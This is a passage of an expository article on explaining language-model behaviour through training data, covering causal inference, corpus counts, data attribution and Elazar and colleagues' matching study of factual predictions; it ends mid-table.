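# Explaining language model behaviour through training data and data-generation interventions

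## What it means to explain an output by its data

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It acquires nearly all of its abilities from its training texts, so one way to explain an output is to look for its causes in those texts. Researchers do this by counting words in the training texts, by editing documents and training again, by estimating how much individual documents contributed, and by training on artificial texts whose properties they control. In related work, researchers keep the trained model fixed and change the process that produces its inputs. In both cases they want to know how the output would differ if the data had been different, and they take their vocabulary from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions.

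Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) posed a small version of that question in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. For example, a model completing "Barack Obama was born in" might name a city because that city often appears near Obama's name. In their illustration, the city that appears most often with Obama in the training texts is Chicago, where he made his early career, but he was born in Honolulu. This makes him a useful case, because for someone who spent a whole life in one city, a model that learned the fact and a model that relies on proximity would give the same answer. A model might also answer by repeating a sentence it has memorised, or by naming whichever place most often follows "was born in", whoever the subject is.

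### From the world to the output

Obama's life is the first link in the chain. Journalists, encyclopedia editors and forum users wrote about it, websites published what they wrote, crawlers collected some of the pages, and developers' filters discarded many of those. This whole sequence of causes is the data-generating process, and the texts that survive it make up the training corpus. A training run converts the corpus into weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Finally someone supplies a prompt, and the weights and the prompt together produce the output:

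world → data-generating process → training corpus → training run → weights → output ← prompt

The step from corpus to weights works by prediction, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model takes in the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position depends only on the probability it gave to the token that really does come next:

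loss = −log p(next token | tokens so far)

If the corpus contains "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" and the model gives Honolulu (treated as a single token) a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3.0 nats (units of log-probability using the natural logarithm). At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7 nats. In gradient descent, the training software averages the loss over a batch of text, computes which direction to change each weight to reduce that average, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the texts in a shuffled order. A number called the seed determines both the starting weights and the order.

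The training loss doesn't measure whether a sentence is true. A sentence about Obama's birth in Honolulu and a sentence about his work in Chicago adjust the same weights by the same rule, so the appearance of "Obama" near "Chicago" could affect a model's answer about where he was born. Elazar and colleagues studied masked models, which fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it, but the principle applies to other language models too. Developers of chat models usually add two more training stages, first on instructions paired with good responses and then on preferences between responses, and the texts used in these stages are also training data.

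An experimenter can intervene upstream of the weights, by changing the corpus or the process that generates it and training again, or downstream, by changing the prompt. Retraining changes the weights, whereas prompting, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, changes only the context and the resulting activity in the network. If a model answers "Chicago" both to "Barack Obama was born in" and to "Barack Obama worked in", the prompts have shown that the verb has little effect on its answer. (Researchers use the term "concept effect" for the change in a prediction when they alter a human-readable property of the input.) But prompting cannot show whether sentences about Chicago in the corpus made the model behave this way.

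Elazar and colleagues drew their version of the chain as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Facts, turns of phrase and co-occurrence counts (how often two terms appear together) feed into sentences, sentences into a dataset, and the dataset into a model. A phrase such as "was born in" also feeds into the prompt, because the researchers build their prompts from such phrases, so wording affects the prediction through both the training data and the prompt. Both the arrows and their absence are assumptions, since leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct influence on another. The team reasoned about the variables over several rounds until they agreed on the graph, and a different graph may give a different causal estimate from the same counts.

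### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

For each pair in a large set of pairs of a person and a city, let X be 1 if the city often appears near the person's name in the corpus, and 0 otherwise. X is a data statistic, a number computed from the corpus. Let Y be 1 if the model names that city as the person's birthplace, and 0 otherwise. The observational probability P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the share of pairs with X = 1 that also have Y = 1 in the existing corpus and model. The interventional probability P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the share of all pairs that would have Y = 1 if somebody edited the texts so that X was 1 for every pair.

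The two numbers come apart when there is a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. The real birthplace is an obvious candidate. A person's birthplace tends to turn up near the name, and texts also state outright that the person was born there, which can teach a model the answer with no help from proximity. Invented figures for 1,000 pairs show how large the gap can be:

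| | City often near the name | Model names the city | City rarely near the name | Model names the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City is the birthplace | 160 pairs | 70% | 40 pairs | 50% |
| City is not the birthplace | 80 pairs | 10% | 720 pairs | 5% |

Simple counting finds that the model names 50% of the frequent cities and about 7% of the rare ones, a difference of 43 points. Most of that comes from birthplaces being frequent. Holding the confounder fixed means comparing within a row, and there the difference is 20 points for birthplaces and 5 points for other cities. Marginalising over it means averaging the rows, weighted by how common each kind of pair is:

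P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Here Z is the confounder. With 200 birthplaces and 800 other cities, the formula gives 22% for frequent cities and 14% for rare ones, a difference of 8 points. This is correct only if Z is the sole confounder. The 8 points is an average over the values of Z, while each row gives the difference with Z fixed. For Obama and Chicago, the relevant difference is the 5 points in the lower row, because Chicago is not where he was born.

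The gap also appears in real training runs. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, trained small models on strings from probabilistic automata, abstract machines that emit symbols as they move between states at random. One automaton produced a mixture of easy and hard strings. The parameter that made hard strings rarer also changed the average string length, so a poor score on hard strings could reflect too few examples, a shift in length, or the difficulty of the task. The team compared two ways of getting a corpus with a given number of examples. In the observational version, they sampled many settings of the automaton and recorded how many examples each produced, which over-represents the settings that tend to produce the given number. In the interventional version, they forced the exact number under every setting.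 The two versions gave different curves in all three experimental set-ups, and in the one that covered many automata, their trends ran in opposite directions.

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) set out the formal apparatus in their review *Causal Inference*. A structural causal model gives each variable an equation and a term for unobserved noise, written ε:

Z = f_Z(ε_Z),  X = f_X(Z, ε_X),  Y = f_Y(Z, X, ε_Y)

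An intervention on X replaces its equation with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Another notation gives each unit, such as a patient or job-seeker, two potential outcomes: Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The individual treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average treatment effect is the mean of that difference over a population. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens for a given unit. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it is why most studies estimate average effects rather than individual ones.

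A counterfactual question goes further than an interventional one because it starts from what actually happened. In an example that Wang and colleagues borrow, someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. As a policy, guessing heads is worth as much as guessing tails, but given that you guessed heads and lost, tails would have won you $10,000. For language models, the interventional question is what models would output if their developers removed the Chicago sentences from the corpus. The counterfactual question is whether a particular model that did output "Chicago" would still have done so without those sentences.

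Both questions need a well-defined treatment, and changing a count is not well defined because it can be done in several ways. Wang and colleagues mention the effect of obesity on heart disease as the classic example of this problem in medicine. To lower the count of "Obama" with "Chicago", one can delete the sentences that contain both, which also removes everything else in them, replace "Chicago" with another city, which raises that city's count, or replace "Obama" with another person. These three treatments may have different effects. Edits to sentences about Barack Obama may well also change what the model outputs about Michelle Obama, which would violate the standard assumption in the potential-outcomes approach that treating one unit leaves the others unaffected.

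### Three meanings of "because of the data"

Attributing the answer "Chicago" to the data can mean that a different corpus would have changed this model's answer, that it would have changed the answers of similar models on average, or only that the answer can be guessed from the corpus. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses notation that helps distinguish these claims. It writes f(S, ξ) for the output of one training run on corpus S with randomness ξ, and F(S) for the expected output over many runs on the same corpus.

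A claim about a particular trained model compares f(S, ξ) with f(S′, ξ), where S′ is the edited corpus and the initial weights and data order stay the same. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this single-model data attribution. They give every training example a multiplier, and setting it to zero removes that example's contribution without changing the order of the others. Because no randomness remains, any change in the output comes from the edit. The fundamental problem of causal inference is less severe here than in medicine, because a computer can repeat a training run exactly. But the comparison requires a second training run, which few people can afford for a large model, so much of the literature is about estimating the result without retraining.

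A claim about models of this kind compares F(S) with F(S′). Suppose 60 of 100 seeds yield "Chicago" on the full corpus and 40 of 100 on the edited one. The average effect is 20 points, yet some of the individual models keep their answer after the edit, and a few may even switch to "Chicago". Ilyas and Engstrom show where this limit comes from by splitting the expected squared error of any prediction f̂ made from the data alone:

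E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better method can shrink the first term. The second is the variation between runs on identical data, which the data therefore cannot explain. An average can also miss part of the data's effect. In a small regression task, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) found one example whose removal shifted the mean prediction most, and another whose removal barely moved the mean but made the predictions of retrained models vary far more. The paper therefore treats the data as determining a whole distribution of models.

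Researchers can easily run a method without knowing which of these quantities it estimates. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Bae and colleagues that influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effect of single training examples, can track something other than the effect of leaving an example out and retraining. The paper recommends deciding which quantity to estimate before choosing an approximation.

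The weakest claim is that the data predict the output. A count of sentences in the training data might predict "Chicago" very well even if deleting those sentences would not change the output. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example: if a system sends harder queries to a larger model, its logs can make the larger model look worse. More logs of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Correcting it requires an assumption that rules out the alternative explanations, or an experiment. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran upstream experiments for *Rewriting History*, editing training documents and retraining. Their results supplement earlier correlational findings on co-occurrence, but the documents that current methods identify as relevant did not fully account for what the models could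 do.

### Internal parts and the history of training

Researchers can also explain an output by studying the model's internal components. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish methods that trace an output to parts of the input, to training examples, or to internal components such as single neurons. They stress that all three kinds of method share techniques, such as removing something to see what changes, taking gradients, and fitting a linear approximation. But the explanations differ in kind. Researchers who disturb neurons while a trained model processes the Obama prompt may find the ones that carry the link to Chicago. They will then know how the weights produce the answer, but not why the model learned the link in training or whether it would have learned it from other text.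 An explanation from data, by contrast, can correctly identify which training sentences mattered without showing what they changed inside the model.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper, *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, that the field has put too much effort into finished models. They recall that when the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which left the model's bias unchanged. They also cite work in which safety training failed when users phrased a request in the past tense or in a less common language. They want researchers to ask "why did the model develop this behavior?" rather than why it did something on a given input. An answer would apply to every model produced by the same process, not just to one set of weights.

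Biderman and colleagues propose practical tests of progress: whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design a run to produce the property. Developers can already predict the loss from model size and computing budget, but they can do much less for particular behaviours. For example, matching the share of women in the training data to labour statistics for a profession does not make an image model depict women in that profession at the same rate, and according to Biderman and colleagues no current training method does. They also insist that researchers say what they are explaining. Averaging over random seeds treats the differences between them as noise, and they complain that work on data attribution often confuses the effect on one actual run with the effect of reshuffling and retraining.

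The paper responds to the objection that engineering gets by without such a theory, and to safety researchers' objection that deployed systems need repairs now. It concedes much to both but argues that repairs made without understanding tend not to carry over to the next model. That is plausible, but the paper itself describes uneven evidence, with real progress on memorisation and very little on fairness. Trott, who also studies training, agrees in *How a model got its weights* that any understanding of a model includes its causal history, but argues for pluralism, saying the field is too young to be confident about the right level of analysis.

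Testing an explanation by removing data and retraining also requires access to the training data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 model releases on 24 points about pretraining. The 27 releases that offered weights but little else averaged 5.2, and the 14 with open data and code averaged 16.1. None of the 27 met the criterion for letting outsiders reproduce its training data, so an outsider who wants to remove the Chicago sentences and retrain has to use a model from the open group.

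## Predicting behaviour from counts in the training corpus

Counting takes the least work of any method for explaining a model's behaviour from its training data. If a model answers some questions well and others badly, a researcher can count how often the people, places or numbers in each question appear in the training corpus, and check whether accuracy rises with the count. It usually does. The method requires no retraining, but it does require an open corpus, such as the Pile, the 800-gigabyte collection used to train GPT-J and Pythia, or Dolma, which was used to train the early OLMo models.

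### How researchers count

The simplest method is to scan the corpus and count exact strings. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) did this for every whole number of fewer than seven digits in the Pile. A scan has to start again for each new query, so researchers now often build an index first. Infini-gram, a widely used tool, sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it. All the places where "born in Honolulu" begins are therefore next to each other in the sorted list, and the software only has to find the first and the last to count them. Building such an index takes a lot of computing. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used 16 large machines for seven days to index the 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's training data.

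Exact search counts strings, but researchers usually want to count people and places. "U.S.A." and "the United States" name the same country, while "us" is mostly a pronoun. Mozafari and colleagues took alternative names from the database Wikidata and used GPT-4.1 to remove the ambiguous ones. Entity linking software uses the context of each mention to assign it an identifier, so two people with the same name get separate counts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) linked 2.1 terabytes of text this way in about three weeks on a 128-core machine. *LMEnt* (2025) also tracks expressions that refer back to a name, and lists 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities in a corpus of only 3.6 billion tokens.

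Most researchers count a fact by counting how often its subject and object appear together, so they must decide how close the two have to be. Razeghi's team used a window of five words, and Kandpal's used a whole document. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used the fixed-length sequences of text given to the model in training. This let them count co-occurrences in the text a model had been trained on by any given checkpoint (a copy of its weights saved during training).

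All these counts contain errors. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents their software had matched to trivia questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained some relevant information, and the rest contained nothing useful. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026), an infini-gram index of Dolma returned no documents containing both "Italy" and "Rome", although "Rome" alone appears millions of times.

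### Counts and correct answers

Razeghi and colleagues asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. They grouped the questions by their first number and computed a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, the model got 36% of the multiplications right, and the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers was 78 percentage points. For addition, accuracy was 88% and the gap was 17 points. Even the rare numbers appear millions of times in the Pile. The paper argues that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well on all of them.

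However, the comparison doesn't control for difficulty. Small and round numbers are among the most common in ordinary text, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. The paper's example of 24 and 23, which are close in size but more than 20 points apart in accuracy, suggests that difficulty isn't the only cause. But when the team had the model convert decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, the gap almost vanished.

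McCoy and colleagues controlled for task difficulty better in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by choosing tasks in which the same procedure works for every example. A shift cipher, for instance, moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whether the hidden sentence is ordinary or odd. They used the probability GPT-2 assigned to a text as a proxy for how common such text is. Models did better when the correct output was a probable string. At first the team couldn't tell whether the input or the output was responsible, because their probabilities were correlated, so they built four versions of a word-swapping task in which either the input or the output was ungrammatical.

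OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 decoded 92% of the shift ciphers with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of a factual question, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its corpus contained around ten such documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. Counting only the subject or only the answer also predicted accuracy, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.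 The single counts seem to have predicted accuracy mainly because common names appear together more often.

More recent studies find the same trend with more accurate counts. *NanoKnow* (2026) used a language model to check that each counted document contains the answer. A small open model, nanochat, was more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 such documents as on those with one to five. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoids having to match documents to facts by inserting invented facts into the corpus a known number of times. Models with 360 million parameters learned quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Studies of natural text suggest much slower learning, possibly because they count documents that mention the person a fact is about without stating the fact.

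Recall rises more steeply with an entity's popularity in some models than in others. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), which measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about an entity, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.24 for the least popular entities to 0.39 for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed below 0.09 at every level of popularity.

### Counts and the probability of each word

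Counts can also predict the probability that a model gives to every word, right or wrong. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and its counts give a crude prediction of what comes next:

P(word | previous four words) ≈ count(all five words) / count(previous four words)

If "she was finally born in" appears 100 times in a corpus and "London" follows 4 times, an n-gram model gives "London" a 4% probability of coming next. When the full sequence never occurs, researchers shorten the context and apply a penalty to the resulting estimate.

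In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared such predictions with the behaviour of 1,418 model checkpoints. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and used three architectures. None of the test sentences appeared in the training corpora. For each checkpoint, they fitted a regression to predict the log-probability of each word from three quantities: the word's overall frequency, its five-word n-gram probability, and how similar its meaning was to that of the preceding words.

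The three quantities accounted for the most variance early in training, when models mostly give high probability to common words whatever the context. This peak ranged from 86% to 98% depending on the model. The fit then dropped sharply as the models came to rely less on word frequency and more on longer sequences, but after the first steps it never fell below 50%, even for the largest models. The drop was greatest in the largest models, at the stage when they were starting to outperform smaller ones on standard tests, so the three quantities leave the most variance unexplained where the models are most capable.

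Michaelov and colleagues also repeated the analysis with n-grams counted in a corpus the model had not been trained on, and the fit barely changed, presumably because large collections of English resemble one another. Kandpal and colleagues likewise found that the numbers of relevant documents for trivia questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across five corpora. A close fit between counts and outputs therefore can't show that a model learned something from particular documents, since counts from a corpus it wasn't trained on might fit almost as well.

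### Counts and what forms inside the model

Merullo and colleagues asked whether frequency also predicts how a model stores facts. As a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", it represents Miles Davis as a list of numbers, s, and its upcoming answer as another list, o. For some relations, one matrix W and one vector b approximately convert every subject into its answer:

o ≈ Ws + b

To test this, the team used the approximation to edit a subject's representation and checked whether the model then gave the answer they had chosen, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Across relations, the success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers co-occurred in training, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the answer alone. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once a relation's subject-answer pairs had co-occurred an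 average of about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Whether a relation reached that number early or late in training made no difference, so high counts do not merely identify models further along in training.

A model can know facts without this structure. OLMo named the constellations of stars with 84% accuracy, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. The pairs had co-occurred about 21 times on average. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) studied 70 relations in eleven models and found that the structure predicts how well models extend new, related knowledge to unseen cases, even after controlling for subject frequency.

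The correlation can also be used in reverse, to estimate counts in an unknown corpus from the model trained on it. Merullo and colleagues fitted a predictor on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. It estimated how often an answer appeared in GPT-J's corpus to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor based on the model's output probabilities and accuracy. Some errors were very large, such as a prediction of nearly a million occurrences for the constellation Boötes, which actually appeared 2,817 times.

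### False answers and facts seen only once

These results are all measured correlations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) instead proves a theorem that links a count to a rate of false answers. The theorem extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023).

Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and three other people have one each. The singleton rate is the number of people who appear exactly once divided by the number of statements (not the number of people), which is 3/10 here. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate how often the next statement will be about someone new. To see why it works, remove each statement in turn and check whether its subject appears in the other nine. It is missing in three of the ten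 cases.

When a question concerns somebody new, a model has nothing to go on and has to pick one of 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong. If it answers as readily as its training texts do, about 30% of its answers will be false. The theorem makes this precise. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures miscalibration. Take a corpus of 100 million birthday statements with a singleton rate of 20%. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015, so at least 18% of the answers will be false, minus δ. With a million statements the bound drops to about 8%, and with 10,000 it is negative and therefore uninformative.

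The theorem holds for any training algorithm, but it rests on strong assumptions:

- The correct answers are random and independent of one another, so no pattern helps with an unseen case.
- The training texts contain no errors, and each fact has only one possible wording. (Relaxing either would probably raise the error rate.)
- The questions come from the same distribution as the training statements.

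The term δ measures miscalibration. A model that always responded "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model and the true distribution give to a set of responses, namely those to which the model gives more than a threshold probability (1/364 for birthdays). Training on next-word prediction pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by rescaling those probabilities. Later training stages can change this, and Kalai and colleagues stress that false answers are inevitable only for base models, which have not been through those stages. They attribute the false answers that remain in finished models largely to tests that reward guessing.

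Birthdays fit the first assumption well, but many other facts don't. If the training texts mention that Mary grew up in France and writes her books in French, a model can guess her native language even if none of them states it.

Experiments support the link between singletons and false statements. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which predict each item from the previous one, on 10,000 facts about films. As they raised the share of facts seen once from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. To test the role of calibration, they also trained T5, a small language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. This made the model overconfident about those examples and cut its false statements by about 40%. In GPT-2 models, late repetition increased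 false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under the original assumptions a model can almost never produce a true statement it has not seen. They instead assumed that some unseen statements are more plausible than others, and trained models to propose chemical formulas for new materials. When more of the chemical systems (combinations of elements) in the training set appeared only once, the models produced more correct new formulas and more false ones. Such datasets are usually more varied, which could explain the result, so in one experiment every training set contained 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 chemical systems. Correct discoveries still rose with the share of systems that appeared only once.

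### Why a good predictor need not be a cause

In these last experiments, researchers set the counts themselves, but in a natural corpus, facts with high counts also differ in other ways. Barack Obama's birthplace appears in more documents than an obscure senator's, and those documents probably state it in more ways and include more related facts that would help a model infer it. Quizzes and exams also favour well-known facts, so a model is more likely to have been trained on the question itself. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) warns that standard multiple-choice tests don't separate the effect of popularity from the effects of question difficulty and answer plausibility.

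Popularity and corpus counts are hard to separate. For 2,000 entities, Mozafari and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.76 between mentions in OLMo 3's corpus and views of the entity's Wikipedia page. When they asked the larger OLMo model which of two entities was more popular, its judgements followed the corpus counts slightly more closely, at 0.80. They conclude that the corpus shapes the model's judgements of popularity. That is hard to dispute, because a model has no direct access to page views, but the result doesn't show whether the number of mentions matters or some other property of the texts, such as the variety of sources or wordings.

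A frequent answer can also be correct by luck. A model that answers "Paris" whenever it is unsure will get questions about France's capital right without knowing anything about the country. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* tested which capital cities models could still name after being damaged by compression. The frequency of the capital's name predicted this better than its co-occurrence with the country did (correlations of 0.56 to 0.78, against 0.34 to 0.55). The country's popularity had no effect once the frequency of the capital's name was held constant. The paper notes that damaged models favour frequent default answers.

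Kandpal and colleagues considered whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. Human annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators had the background text in front of them, so this shows only that the questions were easy to read and answer from a source. The facts may still have been harder to infer or guess.

Their retraining experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus. Then they sampled 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and trained again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It hardly fell on questions that had originally had few, most of which the model had already got wrong.

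This makes a causal effect likely, but its size is uncertain. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. The team tried to account for this by considering only questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training could have lowered accuracy on those too. Questions whose documents remained would have been a useful comparison. Deleting every relevant document also can't show what happens when a count rises from 100 to 1,000. Nadkarni and colleagues have since made more targeted replacements in OLMo 2's training data, while Elazar and colleagues tried to adjust for confounders without retraining.

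Another approach is to change the frequencies for everything at once. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two countries is larger. Larger countries appear more often in text (a correlation of 0.62), so a model that picks the more familiar name will often be right. Pairs such as France and Brazil help distinguish this strategy from comparing sizes, because France is mentioned about three times as often but Brazil has about fifteen times the area.

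Chan and colleagues trained small models on natural text with some added comparison sentences. When asked which country was larger, the models at first picked the one they had seen more often in training. Later they favoured whichever came first or last in the question, and finally they picked the correct one. When the researchers selected the natural text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the early preference for familiar names became much weaker. When they balanced the comparison sentences as well, the preference almost disappeared and the models learned the correct answers sooner. The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, though not every phase appeared in every task. The researchers could only observe the pattern in those models, since they did not retrain them on balanced text.

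## Estimating a causal effect from counts without retraining

Retraining a model on changed data is the most direct way to test whether a count matters, but each test requires another training run. Elazar and colleagues looked for a way to estimate the effect from existing models and corpora alone. They listed the variables that could distort the comparison and compared cases that were alike in those variables, as epidemiologists do when they cannot run a trial.

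The study used prompts about facts. A knowledge base supplies triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), and a pattern such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]" turns each triple into a sentence. The researchers hid the object, France in this example, and had a masked model fill the gap, allowing only answers that the knowledge base lists for the same relation. Without that restriction, a model could complete "True Detective was originally aired on" with "TV", which is true but isn't the fact in question.

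### Three shortcuts and a causal graph

The team tested three hypotheses about how a model might answer without having learned the fact:

- **Exact match:** the model repeats the object from a sentence that appeared word for word in its training texts.
- **Pattern-object co-occurrence:** the model names the object that appears most often with the pattern, whoever the subject is.
- **Subject-object co-occurrence:** the model names the object that appears most often with the subject, whatever the pattern.

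A model that repeats sentences will tend to fail when the prompt is reworded. A model that follows the pattern will give different people the same birthplace, and a model that follows the subject will complete both "Paris is the capital of" and "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

If no training text mentions where Enrico Fermi was born, guessing an Italian city from his name is a sensible shortcut. But the knowledge base draws on Wikipedia, which all the tested models had in their training data, so Elazar's team treats reliance on a shortcut as a failure to learn something the model had seen. This standard is strict because models often fail to learn facts that appear only a few times.

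In the team's causal graph, the subject, object and relation determine whether a triple is true. The true triples determine how often each subject appears with each object, and therefore which object each subject appears with most often. The graph ends in three yes-or-no outcomes, one for each hypothesis, which record whether the model's answer is the object the shortcut would give.

### The backdoor formula

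A confounder creates what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls a backdoor path, a route through the graph that links cause and outcome by way of something that affects both. A standard algorithm finds which variables a researcher must hold fixed to block all such paths. The effect then follows from the same averaging formula as in the birthplace example:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

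For the three hypotheses, the graph gives these variables:

| Shortcut | X (the supposed cause) | Z (what the formula averages over) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The complete sentence is in the corpus | The pattern, whether the triple is true, and the subject-object count |
| Pattern-object | The object is the pattern's most frequent one | Whether the complete sentence is in the corpus |
| Subject-object | The object is the subject's most frequent companion | The subject-object count |

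Invented numbers show how much the adjustment can matter. Take 1,000 facts, half of them common in the corpus and half rare, and for each fact one object that the model might favour. This object is the subject's most frequent companion for 80% of the common facts and 20% of the rare ones:

| | Object is the top companion | Model names it | Object is not the top companion | Model names it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
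| Common facts | 400 | 80% | 100 | 70% |
| Rare facts | 100 | 30% | 400 | 20% |

Without adjustment, the model names 350 of the 500 top companions and 150 of the 500 other objects:

raw difference = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

The formula instead gives each row half the weight, because half of all facts are common:

adjusted difference = (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) − (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10

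Three quarters of the raw difference arises because the model outputs the favoured object more often for common facts, whether or not that object is the top companion.

The remaining 10 points are a causal effect only under two assumptions, which *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* (2024) states in their standard form. Unconfoundedness means that, once Z is fixed, the treatment is unrelated to the outcomes a case would have with and without it:

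Y(0), Y(1) ⊥ X | Z

In the example, nothing else within a row can be allowed to affect both an object's rank and the model's answer. Positivity means that each row contains both kinds of case. If the favoured object were the top companion for all 500 common facts, the researcher would have nothing to compare them with.

### Choosing the cases

Elazar and colleagues defined a case, the equivalent of a patient in a medical study, as a combination of subject, object, relation and pattern. Most combinations are useless because no reasonable model would answer that Obama was born in "math", so the team kept only objects of the right type, such as places for "was born in".

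They then used matching, which pairs each treated case with an untreated one whose confounders are as similar as possible. They tested exact match by comparing two wordings of the same fact. For example, "The Big Bang Theory was originally aired on CBS" appears in the corpus, but "CBS debuted The Big Bang Theory" does not. They tested the two kinds of co-occurrence by keeping the subject and pattern fixed and comparing the most frequent object with the next most frequent.

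One example is Safari, Apple's web browser. Safari appears with "Apple" in 269 sentences and with "Google" in 256, so Apple is the treated case and Google the control. A model completed "Safari is a product of" with "Apple", which counts as 1 for the Apple case and 0 for the Google case. It completed "Safari was sold to" with "Boeing", which counts as 0 for both.

Both cases in such a pair therefore have the same prompt and the same answer. The estimated effect is roughly the share of prompts on which the model names the top companion, minus the share on which it names the runner-up. To hold the subject-object count roughly fixed, the team sorted the counts into five bins: 0–1, 2–10, 11–100, 101–1,000, and more than 1,000.

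An anti-pattern is a prompt, such as "Safari was sold to", that calls for the same type of object as the original relation but probably has a different answer. Prompts that express the true relation cannot alone reveal whether a model ignores the relation, because the object that appears most often with the subject is often also the correct answer. The paper introduces 194 anti-patterns for 35 relations. It does not borrow patterns from other relations, partly because two relations can share an answer, as when people work in the country where they were born.

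### What the estimates were

The study covered 32 masked models from three families: BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. Twenty-five of them were MultiBERTs, copies of BERT-base that differ only in their random seeds. Elazar and colleagues report average treatment effects in percentage points:

| Model | Subject-object | Pattern-object | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.54 | 12.42 | 2.95 |
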